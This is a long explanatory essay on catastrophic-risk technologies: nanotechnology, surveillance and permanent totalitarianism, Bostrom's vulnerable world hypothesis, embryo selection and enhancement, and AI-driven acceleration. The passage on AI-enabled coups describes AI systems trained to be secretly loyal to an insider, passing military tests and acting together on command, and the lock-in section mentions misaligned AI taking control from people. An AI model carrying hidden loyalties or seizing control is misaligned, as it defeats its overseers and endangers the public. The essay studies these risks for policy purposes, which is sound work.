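The hard path uses scanning probe microscopes, whose extremely fine tips can move single atoms. IBM researchers spelled out the company's name in atoms in 1989, and in 2004 an Australian project placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. Snodin saw little improvement in the basic technique after 1989. But *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, a mailing-list post online by June 2026, quotes a paper that reports "simultaneous spatial and chemical control" over building carbon structures by mechanical positioning. If the result holds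 up, it adds to Smalley's short list. The post cites a favourable review by Google's chatbot Gemini, which is much weaker evidence than a replication by another laboratory. Controlling individual reactions is also far from producing material by the kilogram.

AI affects the forecasts more than any of these results does. Snodin reached part of his 4–5% by multiplying a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible, and a 40% chance that the AI would lead to it before 2040, which gives about 3%. Someone who now gives transformative AI a 50% chance but keeps his other two figures would get 10% for this part. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra as expecting that superhuman AI agents might develop molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of starting.

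Drexler, the main advocate of molecular nanotechnology, now writes mostly about AI. In his article on AI and nanotechnology, he says deep learning has opened a path to molecular machinery, but he concedes that readers can ignore this prospect "for most practical purposes", because more ordinary advances from AI already call for much the same changes in policy. This gives a funder little reason to plan for nanotechnology separately from AI. It would still be worth paying someone to watch for a molecular machine that can build a working part of another one.

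## The case that surveillance could fix one political order in place

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder thought two dangers of molecular manufacturing were much greater than the others: war with the weapons it could produce, and domination by governments that had the factories. But a government can dominate people without nanotechnology. Cameras, phones and software that interprets recordings already exist and keep getting cheaper. Surveillance is also unusual among the technologies compared here because Bostrom has set out an argument for much more of it, even though he worries about permanent tyranny.

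### How totalitarian regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote the same book's chapter on totalitarian governments, which he defines as those that try to remake human nature. They have an official ideology, a single party and a police force that rules by terror, and they control the economy, the army and the means of communication. Caplan cites estimates that the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany about 25 million and Maoist China about 65 million.

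Caplan adds that such a regime also does harm indirectly, because people are afraid to report bad news when it sounds like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A totalitarian world might therefore be slow to notice a new disease or a failing crop, though Caplan grants that such regimes do well at tasks that need only brute force.

None of the three stayed totalitarian for long by historical standards. In a 2005 post on Econlib, Caplan asks whether that was inherent or accidental. Totalitarian regimes hardly count as a global catastrophic risk if they always fail within a few generations, but if these failed through bad luck and mistakes, later rulers could learn to avoid the mistakes.

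Caplan thinks succession matters most. A founder may be a true believer, but the officials who follow him have often seen how people live elsewhere. To last, a regime needs reliable heirs, but it can't shield them from demoralising comparisons while freer countries exist. He thinks a regime could become permanent through technology that solves the succession problem, or through a world government that leaves no other country to compare with.

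Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman go through similar causes in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), and suggest how each might disappear:

| What ended or changed past regimes | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let people resume fairly normal lives | Longer lives for rulers, or AI systems that keep to the founder's aims |
| Loss of faith in the ruling party | Soviet party members saw that people in other countries were richer and happier | A world government |
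| Foreign enemies | Germany's defeat in 1945 | A world government |
| Defection by supporters | Soldiers who stage a coup or let one succeed | Automated armies and police |
| Revolt by everyone else | Popular revolutions | Overwhelming force, and surveillance that finds rebels early |

Longer lives may matter less than Caplan's account suggests. Finnveden and his co-authors report an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, since most lose power for reasons other than ageing. But the average dictator is a poor model for Stalin and Mao, who both died in office.

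On Econlib (2008), Caplan quotes his chapter's estimate of a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 0.5% per century. He calls the figure guesswork and says he has never lost sleep over it.

Suppose a regime has a one-in-70 chance of ending in any year, which roughly fits the Soviet Union's lifespan. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is (69/70)¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in a million. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would have to cut the yearly risk to about one in 1,400. Better policing alone is unlikely to do that, because even a regime with a well-informed secret police has foreign enemies and leaders who will die.

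### How AI could make a regime last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove nearly all of the remaining risk. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They don't assume superintelligence. A regime with such systems would have to do three things:

1. **Preserve its aims.** A written constitution leaves later readers to argue about what it means. A regime could instead store an AI system that understood the founders' wishes in detail and could judge new cases. Digital copies also resist decay. If each copy of a piece of data independently has a 1% chance of damage, a majority vote among three copies gives the wrong answer about once in 3,400 times, and a vote among five about once in 100,000.
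2. **Keep its staff loyal.** AI systems would replace the soldiers and officials who might defect. Experience could gradually change a system's values, so the regime could reset it regularly to a tested state. For a difficult decision it could start up several fresh copies of the original, brief each one differently and have them vote.
3. **Prevent disruption.** The regime would store copies of everything it needed in many places, so no local disaster could destroy it. It would watch everyone else closely enough to stop them building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving to settle other planets.

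Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such an institution could last for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They regard the first and third steps as solid and the second as less certain, since nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the aims its makers intend. If that problem remains unsolved while AI keeps improving, they expect AI with the wrong aims to take control from people.

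They argue that such a lasting regime is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They also assume that the regime already dominates the world because most economic and military powers have agreed to set it up, which is hard to picture today. But a regime wouldn't need all this technology at the start. It could first make itself safe for a few decades, then use that time to extend its expected life to several centuries, and so on. This is the most worrying part of the argument, because nobody would have to decide at any point to fix the future permanently.

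Lock-in could also preserve something good, such as a ban on certain weapons or the right to vote. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that institutions might resist all change except through approved sources, such as elections. A constitution that is hard to amend already works a little like this.

### Taking power with few helpers

A lasting world regime would have to begin somewhere. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) describe one possible beginning in *AI-enabled coups*. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could make it unnecessary:

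- A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- Someone inside an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal to him. They would pass the army's tests, enter service and act together when he chose.
- A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself, and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until it was strong enough to take over.

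Another forum post, *Here Are The Pathways*, adds enhanced surveillance to the list of routes and notes that there has been little empirical work on any of them. Surveillance would probably help new rulers most just after a coup, when they would have to find their opponents before those opponents could organise.

*Mythos and AI-enabled coups* applies the argument to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking skills. It predicts that rival companies will soon match those skills and that models anyone can download will eventually have them too. A small group could then disable important computer systems at a critical moment without overwhelming force. This prediction is hard to reconcile with the third route above, which works only while one group has the best systems to itself. If hacking skills spread quickly, more people could cause chaos, but that is much easier than governing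 afterwards, and the government and its other opponents would have the same tools.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that companies check their AI systems for secret loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers is cheap and doesn't depend on detecting those loyalties. But a commenter on their forum post points out that politicians might respond to the fear of a coup by putting their allies in charge of AI companies.

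In *Stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours says permanent totalitarian rule isn't particularly likely, because a regime would face serious technical problems as well as resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. That seems right for the next few decades, but resistance matters less as a regime becomes able to automate more of its policing.

### What surveillance has done so far

The best evidence that AI surveillance protects a government comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI with data on where and when unrest occurred. Places with more unrest may differ from others in many ways, so they used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious link to police budgets.

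"AI-tocracy", a 2023 paper on China, found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. Weather that usually favours protest then led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. The companies that won the contracts developed more new software for both the state and private customers, and became more likely to export. Repression therefore helped to pay for better AI, which could make repression more effective.

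This is much better evidence than a list of installed cameras, because it measures what happened after they were installed. But it covers only street protest in a state that was already stable. A regime can also end because its next leader no longer believes in the ideology, which facial recognition can't detect.

Democracies are still arguing over the same tools. Since February 2025, European Union law has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. In the United States, immigration officers began using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that year to identify people from photographs of their faces, and several senators asked their agency to stop. Unlike in China, legislatures in these democracies can still object, but exceptions to limits on surveillance tend to grow after an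 attack.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom makes the argument for more surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if an atomic bomb had needed only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, rather than plutonium or highly enriched uranium. To persuade other physicists to keep quiet, Szilard would have had to tell them why, and that would have spread the secret. Sooner or later any good science student could have worked it out. Governments could not have removed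 all the glass and metal, and some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

The hypothesis itself is more general. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition, which describes the present world, has three features:

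- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing illegal acts, even acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- No dependable mechanism solves global problems that require countries to cooperate, especially when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

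"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (1.2 billion of the 8 billion people alive) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types:

- **Type-1:** mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it, as with the bombs made of glass and metal.
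- **Type-2a:** powerful states can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. The Cold War would have been like this if submarines had been easy to track, because a country could then have struck first without fearing much retaliation.
- **Type-2b:** a great many people each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up. His example is a world in which ordinary emissions cause 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C.
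- **Type-0:** a technology carries a hidden risk, so people who mean no harm cause a disaster by accident. A physics experiment might start converting the planet into an exotic form called strange matter.

He considers the strange-matter disaster extremely unlikely, but scientists sometimes get such predictions wrong. They expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to produce an explosion of 6 megatons, but it produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

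### The argument for watching everyone

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He dismisses a general halt to technology as unrealistic and extremely costly. Changing people's motives would do little against type-1 threats. Suppose 100,000 people would use a terrible weapon, and the number of users needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range from 1 to 100,000. Halving the number of willing people to 50,000 would help only if the number needed was between 50,000 and 100,000. The chance of that is log₁₀(2) ÷ 5, or about 6%. Bostrom himself estimates that halving the number of willing people might reduce type-1 risk by 5 or 10%.

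That leaves preventive policing, which would stop individuals before they act, and global governance, which would stop states. Policing is the main remedy for type-1 threats, and governance for type-2a and type-2b. Governance would also deal with any country that refused to police its own citizens. Bostrom thinks the two together could protect against most vulnerabilities.

Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a set of cameras and microphones worn around the neck. AI would analyse the recordings as they arrive and flag anything suspicious to a human officer, who could question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, governments could monitor everyone on Earth for less than 1% of world output.

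That figure is a condition rather than a forecast. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, $140 each comes to about $1.1 trillion a year, which was slightly more than 1% of world output at market exchange rates and less than 1% after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries. The equipment price also excludes the cost of persuading or forcing several billion people to wear it.

The surveillance system would have to exist before the danger appeared. A worldwide monitoring network takes years to build, but a blogger might explain how to misuse a discovery within a week or so of a laboratory publishing it. International agreements are even slower. Countries have spent more than $10 trillion on nuclear weapons and still haven't agreed to get rid of them. Bostrom therefore suggests that governments could build the capacity for intense surveillance in advance and leave most of it unused. He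 admits that this would mean building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism".

### Mistakes, abuse and permanence

Even an honest government would make mistakes. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be 8,000 people worldwide. If the monitoring wrongly accused one innocent person in a thousand each year, it would accuse 8 million, or about 1,000 for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even that ratio would require the system to wrongly accuse no more than about one person in 10,000 a year.

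Missed plotters are a harder problem. If a single person could release a pathogen that killed billions and all 8,000 tried, the police could have no more than about a 1 in 76,000 chance of missing each one if they were to have a 90% chance of stopping every attack. The case for total surveillance is therefore weakest for such weapons, even though they seem to justify it most. It is stronger for weapons that destroy one city at a time, because civilisation could survive a few successful attacks.

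Bostrom accepts that rulers might abuse the system. It could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good, because nobody could try an alternative and show that it worked better. He also notes that an AI police force could remove the fear of revolt, which is one reason governments don't massacre their own people, although such a government would also have less need of massacres to stay in power.

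Caplan goes further, warning in the chapter he quotes on Econlib that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government, and that unification could be a greater threat than the dangers it was meant to prevent. He adds that few past problems turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed at the time. That is a fair point about poverty or crime, but it is little reassurance if somebody does discover how to make a bomb from glass and metal.

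One of Bostrom's two main replies is that a crisis might produce a worse system than any that a government would design in calm conditions, so starting a careful project early could reduce the risk of totalitarianism. This is plausible, though governments have used the same reasoning to justify emergency powers that they then kept.

His other reply is *structured transparency*, which means designing an information system so that it discloses only what a particular check requires. Several independent bodies would have to give permission before the system could operate, and names and faces would be removed where possible. In DNA screening, for example, software could show an official only whether an order matched a dangerous sequence, without revealing anything about the customer's other research.

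This would be better than having people watch the video, and it would protect well against a curious employee or one corrupt agency. If five bodies must all agree, and each independently has a 10% chance of falling under a tyrant's control, the chance that all five do is one in 100,000. But a successful coup would probably capture all five together, and the new rulers could rewrite the software. Bostrom says only that there may be no fundamental barrier to such a system, and leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

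The strongest objection is that humanity could recover from much of the devastation Bostrom wants to prevent, since he deliberately set his threshold below existential catastrophe, but could not recover from a permanent tyranny. Someone who gives great weight to the distant future might therefore accept a higher risk of losing 1.2 billion people to avoid a smaller risk of permanent tyranny, which is an uncomfortable conclusion. The choice is easier if the urn contains a technology that would kill everybody. Bostrom mentions that possibility but doesn't rest his argument on it.

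### Is there a black ball?

Bostrom regards the truth of his vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence against it, since a dangerous invention may not have come up yet. The hypothesis sets no date, so no number of safe centuries could refute it. Under Bostrom's broad definition of technology, a doctrine that justified total surveillance could itself be a "black ball", his term for an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it.

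The urn metaphor also makes inventions look more random than they are. Biologists warned about mirror bacteria, for example, before anyone could make them. Bostrom accepts that the metaphor needs changing, and suggests imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour. If scientists can often recognise a dangerous line of research early, they can avoid or restrict it, which weakens the case for watching everybody.

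He says himself that it might be prudent to start with narrower measures. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle the most dangerous organisms. These measures would monitor perhaps thousands of specialists instead of 8 billion people, and a later government could abolish the measures without defeating an automated police force.

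## The case for changing human beings themselves

Human enhancement would change people's abilities, whereas surveillance only limits what they do. Supporters of enhancement say that altering minds and bodies is the most direct way to change the human condition, since that condition includes lifespan and mental capacity. They also say that more capable people would be better at handling every other danger, including engineered pathogens and AI.

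The first claim is close to true by definition, but a direct change can still be small. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* (2008) more cautiously calls enhancement "one important way" to change the human condition. The second claim also depends on the effects being large and on people using the extra ability well.

### Drugs, training, implants and longer lives

Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, survey methods that range from education and coffee to gene therapy. They include external aids such as computers, because these also extend what a mind can do. By that standard, people have enhanced themselves for thousands of years, and any new method has to be compared with existing ones such as schooling.

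Drugs offer little cognitive enhancement by comparison. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled trials of three stimulants. Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, improved performance by about 0.12 standard deviations. That would be about 2 points on an IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, and the gain would last only while the drug was active.

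Training can have huge effects, but they tend to be narrow. In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and William Chase described a student, Steve Faloon, who practised repeating strings of digits for more than 230 hours. He went from 7 digits to 79, partly by thinking of groups of digits as running times. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could repeat only about six.

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, often through implanted electrodes, so that a computer can act on them. Current trials mostly aim to restore lost abilities. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, gave its first device to a paralysed man in January 2024, and he learned to move a cursor by thought. In September 2025 the company said 12 people had its implants. In November 2025 American regulators allowed another company, Paradromics, to begin testing an implant meant to restore speech.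 In a Stanford trial published in 2023, a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produced 62 words a minute through an implant, though the software got about a quarter of them wrong. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so an implant can help a patient greatly and still work less well than a healthy voice.

*SRG 4*, an online reading guide to *Superintelligence*, summarises why Bostrom expected little enhancement from implants. Surgery carries serious risks, people already have good ways of taking in and conveying information, and the brain's own processing is probably the bottleneck. One person also couldn't simply download another's knowledge, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. The trials above don't contradict him, because they don't test whether an implant helps a healthy person think.

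A large enough increase in lifespan would create a posthuman condition by itself, but there is little evidence from humans that one is possible. In a 2009 study, the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice by roughly 10%, even though they started taking it late in life. No trial has shown that a drug can lengthen human life by slowing ageing. *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky et al., 2024) reports that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations has risen more slowly since 1990, though it says a treatment for ageing itself could change this. A 10% increase would extend an 80-year life to 88 years, far below Bostrom's threshold of 500.

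### How much could parents gain by choosing an embryo?

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and a clinic has to choose which one to implant first. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a *polygenic score*, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. Parents who wanted a more intelligent child could then choose the embryo with the highest score. The average benefit is

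**expected gain = E(n) × s × r**

E(n) is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The spread, *s*, is the standard deviation in IQ among sibling embryos due to the variants in the score. The accuracy, *r*, is the correlation between the score and the true combined effect of those variants.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated the most that selection could achieve. Their calculation, which *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* reproduces, goes as follows:

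1. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance is 15² = 225. They took common genetic variants to account for half of this, or 112.5.
2. Siblings share half of their genetic material on average, which halves the variance again, to 56.25. The spread is therefore √56.25 = 7.5 points.
3. They assumed a perfect score, so *r* = 1. With ten embryos E(n) is 1.54, and the gain is 1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points.

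Real polygenic scores are far from perfect. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues tested one on 919 young Greek men and found that it explained 4.3% of the variance in their IQs. If common variants explain 50% of the variance, the score's accuracy is √(4.3 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.29, and the gain from choosing among ten embryos falls to about 3.4 IQ points.

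Karavani and colleagues also simulated embryos by pairing the men's genomes at random. Choosing the best of ten embryos gained about 3 points, and choosing the best of five, a typical number for one round of IVF, gained about 2.5.

Even these figures may overstate how well the scores work. USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* reports a warning from the economist Patrick Turley and his co-authors that scores predict much less well when comparing embryos. For example, parents who pass on variants linked to education may also own more books. This helps a score predict differences between strangers, but not between siblings, who grow up with the same books. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses comparisons within families and estimates that common variants could explain at most 14% of the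 variance in IQ, compared with 4.9% for a recent score. At 14%, the spread among embryos is 15 × √(0.14 ÷ 2) ≈ 4.0 points, so choosing among ten embryos with even a perfect score would gain only about 6 points.

| Embryos | Perfect score, variants explain 50% | Perfect score, variants explain 14% | Score that explains 4.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
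| 100 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 12.9 | 7.1 |

The 14% ceiling could be too low, because short tests measure intelligence imperfectly and the estimate omits rare genetic variants. But practical losses reduce the gain from selection, since the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. When *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* allowed for such losses in two groups of IVF patients, the gain with the scores available in 2016 was only 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

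The result for any one family is also uncertain, even if selection raises the average. Karavani and colleagues imagine average parents who choose from ten embryos using a much better score, one that explains 15% of the variance in IQ. Their child's expected IQ is about 106, but the 95% range runs from 88 to 125, and the child still has about a one-in-four chance of being below average.

The effect on society is smaller still. About 1% of American parents used IVF in 2016. If genetic selection had raised all their children's IQs by 3 points, the average for children born that year would have risen by 0.03 points. *SRG 4* notes that IQ scores rose by about 3 points per decade for much of the twentieth century without any genetic selection.

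### Repeating the selection

Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They thought the effects could be very large if it were combined with growing eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory could turn the best embryos into new eggs and sperm, combine those to make more embryos, and repeat the selection without waiting for each generation to grow up. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations, and that the main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells.

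Bostrom's posthuman threshold is two standard deviations above the current human maximum. If IQ followed a normal curve all the way up, the highest score among 8 billion people would be about 195, which puts the threshold at about 225, or 125 points above today's average. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that ten rounds of one-in-ten selection would add less than 130 points, which might just reach the threshold. If common variants explain 14% of the variance rather than 50%, the same ten rounds would add less than about 70.

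Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* suggests that human IQs above 1,000 might be possible, citing broiler chickens, which breeders have made more than four times larger since 1957. The article concedes that such scores may be meaningless. Chickens are also poor evidence about minds, since breeders could measure each bird's size and discard their failures.

### What companies offer, and what editing could add

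Companies have sold polygenic embryo screening since 2019, according to *What embryo selection can't do (yet)*, and the first baby from a screened embryo was born in 2020. Turley, Meyer and colleagues (2021) raised concerns in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in *Problems with Using Polygenic Scores to Select Embryos*, but the market kept growing. In June 2025 the American company Nucleus Genomics announced a $5,999 service that compared embryos on disease risks and on traits including IQ.

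*How to Make Superbabies*, an advocate's account, says that embryo screening by another company, Heliospect, could add 3 to 7 IQ points. The lower figure is plausible, but if the 14% ceiling is right, a gain of 7 points would require a perfect genetic score and about 16 embryos, three times the usual number.

Gene editing could in principle create variants that neither parent carries, but the expected gain in intelligence is small. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* assumes that a clinic could safely make five edits, each worth 0.2 IQ points, and that only one in ten of the variants in a genetic score causes the difference. The others tend to sit near a variant that does. The expected gain is therefore 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1 points, and it would be only 1 point even if scientists knew every causal variant.

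Hundreds of safe edits would change that conclusion, though nobody can yet safely edit many variants at once in an embryo. The companion page *Embryo Editing* now describes its 2016 analysis as obsolete and refers readers to a 2025 paper by Peter Visscher and colleagues, who modelled how such editing would affect the risk of common diseases.

The only well-documented births after embryo editing followed experiments by the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first two in 2018 and went to prison. Investors have since become interested again. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a company researching heritable editing, had raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI. The company says it aims to prevent disease. Earlier that year, three scientific and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable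 editing.

### Equality, giftedness and autonomy

Fukuyama argues in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on a nature all humans share, and that people who could buy better genes for their children might stop regarding everyone else as equals. A gain of 3 points hardly threatens equality, since far larger differences already exist. The worry is more serious for iterated selection, whose first embryos might cost millions of dollars. Scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' participants, so a public subsidy alone wouldn't make access equal.

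The philosopher Michael Sandel, in *The Case against Perfection* (2007), objects to the attitude behind enhancement. He thinks people should see their talents as gifts for which they can't take full credit, because this keeps the successful humble and more willing to help the unlucky. Parents who design a child lose some of that humility and become answerable for traits that used to be a matter of chance. Sandel also dislikes ambitious parents' use of tutors and coaches, so pointing to it, as critics commonly do, doesn't show that he contradicts himself.

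In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that choosing a child's genes could undermine her autonomy. A person can question her upbringing and reject it, he says, but she can't do the same with genes her parents chose for her, and she might no longer feel that she is the sole author of her life. The argument applies most clearly to editing, because a child selected as an embryo has the genes she would have had anyway, and without the selection she would probably not exist.

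In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord suspect that many opponents of enhancement have a status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable supplies and others with frequent power cuts. In both groups, close to 60% preferred the combination of price and reliability they already had.

The reversal test is to ask anyone who thinks raising human intelligence would be bad whether lowering it would be good. Someone who thinks both would be bad must believe the present level is at or near the best possible one, and needs to explain why. A good explanation might be that people have adapted to the present level, or that any change is risky.

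Bostrom and Ord address those explanations with a second thought experiment. A chemical in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, so doctors use a permanent gene therapy to raise it by the same amount. Later the chemical disappears and its effect wears off, so people will become more intelligent than before unless they undo the therapy. Few would want to undo it, which suggests that the original level wasn't special.

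This test is a strong reply to a vague fear that greater intelligence must have bad results. It doesn't answer Fukuyama, who worries about how widely ability varies rather than its average level. Most people who think more inequality would be bad also think less would be good, so they pass the test. Sandel and Habermas pass it as well. They object to the act of choosing a child's intelligence, so they would condemn parents who deliberately lowered it as well as parents who raised it. The test doesn't address that objection because it compares only consequences.

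### Smarter people before smarter machines

Some researchers on AI risk want enhancement mainly because they think people aren't yet intelligent enough to build a safe superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), call for halting its development and suggest augmenting human intelligence as a possible way forward. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long been interested in this. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) says that iterated embryo selection and whole brain emulation might be the only two ways of increasing human intelligence that could substantially shift the odds of getting safe AI first.

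According to the same post, the odds might instead get worse. A more intelligent population might be wiser, but it would also contain better AI developers. MIRI thought many people could work on powerful AI in parallel, whereas safety research was harder to divide up. More talent could therefore speed up AI development more than safety research.

Cognitive enhancement could also worsen dangers other than AI. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that it would increase the number of people able to cause mass destruction, unless moral enhancement came with it. In Sandberg and Nelson's model of biological attacks, a modest rise in competence at each step greatly increased the expected number of releases. It is therefore doubtful that more capable people would be better at handling the dangers that capable people create.

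Enhancement would also be slow, which is an objection even if it made people wiser. An embryo chosen in 2027 would become a 25-year-old researcher in about 2053. Suppose 10,000 couples with average scores each had one child, and selection raised the children's expected IQ by 3 points. About 26 of the children would have an IQ above 145, compared with 14 without selection, a gain of about a dozen people after a quarter of a century. Iterated selection could produce many more, but it has not been developed yet.

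A commenter on *SRG 4* rewrites Good's argument for an intelligence explosion with people in place of machines. In this version, an ultraintelligent person could produce even better people, who could then do the same. Each cycle would take at least 20 years unless laboratories could run it without waiting for each generation to grow up, whereas an AI company can train a new model in months.

The plan looked more practical when AI seemed further off. According to the same 2014 reading guide, AI experts tended to expect human-level AI around the middle of the century, when a child conceived in 2014 would be in her mid-thirties. METR has since measured rapid progress in AI, which makes it hard to count on having that long. Editing the brains of living adults would avoid the wait, but nobody has shown how to deliver hundreds of precise edits safely to billions of brain cells. Without such a method,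 governments would have to hold back superintelligence for about three decades before the first enhanced researchers could contribute much.

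## Does AI drive the other technologies?

Advanced AI might find a safe way to edit billions of brain cells, or help someone design a virus or a molecular machine. If AI speeds up all the other technologies, working on AI is partly working on them too; otherwise, each needs its own researchers and money.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI would speed up almost everything. They think AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years once it can replace human researchers. People would then have to make decisions in quick succession about what they call grand challenges, each of which could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand.

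Such challenges include AI taking control, new bioweapons, swarms of insect-sized drones, much larger nuclear arsenals, atomically precise manufacturing, automated armies loyal to one ruler, and surveillance that helps that ruler stay in power. They also include the rights of digital minds and claims to resources in space. Longer healthy lives are among the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore treat engineered biology, nanotechnology, surveillance and life extension largely as technologies that AI would bring sooner.

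They worry about speed because human decisions wouldn't speed up to match. If the events of the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

### How they reach a century in a decade

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI systems can together do almost all the thinking that research requires, but a shortage of electricity prevents larger training runs. Each year, better algorithms still make AI 2.5 times as efficient, and companies double the computing power they use to run it. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold in a decade.

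Progress grows much less than effort, because researchers duplicate each other's work and the easiest discoveries come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both with a standard formula from growth economics:

**growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4**

*S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 reflects duplicated work, and dividing by A^2.4 reflects the growing difficulty of new discoveries. To make technology advance ten times as fast, effort has to jump about 21.5-fold and then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. After ten years, effort would be 21.5 × 1.4¹⁰, or roughly 620, times its original level. A ten-millionfold increase is far more than enough, and by their calculation it would produce over 300 years of progress.

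The machines in this scenario don't exist yet. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such machines within two decades, and perhaps well within one.

The result depends even more on how much extra thinking helps when experiments remain scarce. Wages make up about 70% of American research spending, so MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version in which thinking contributes 70% and physical work and equipment 30%. In this version, extra thinking can make up for a shortage of laboratories. In a footnote they try a harsher formula, in which extra thinking helps less and less because the remaining work has to wait for experiments that run one after another. They concede that the case then "no longer seems clear".

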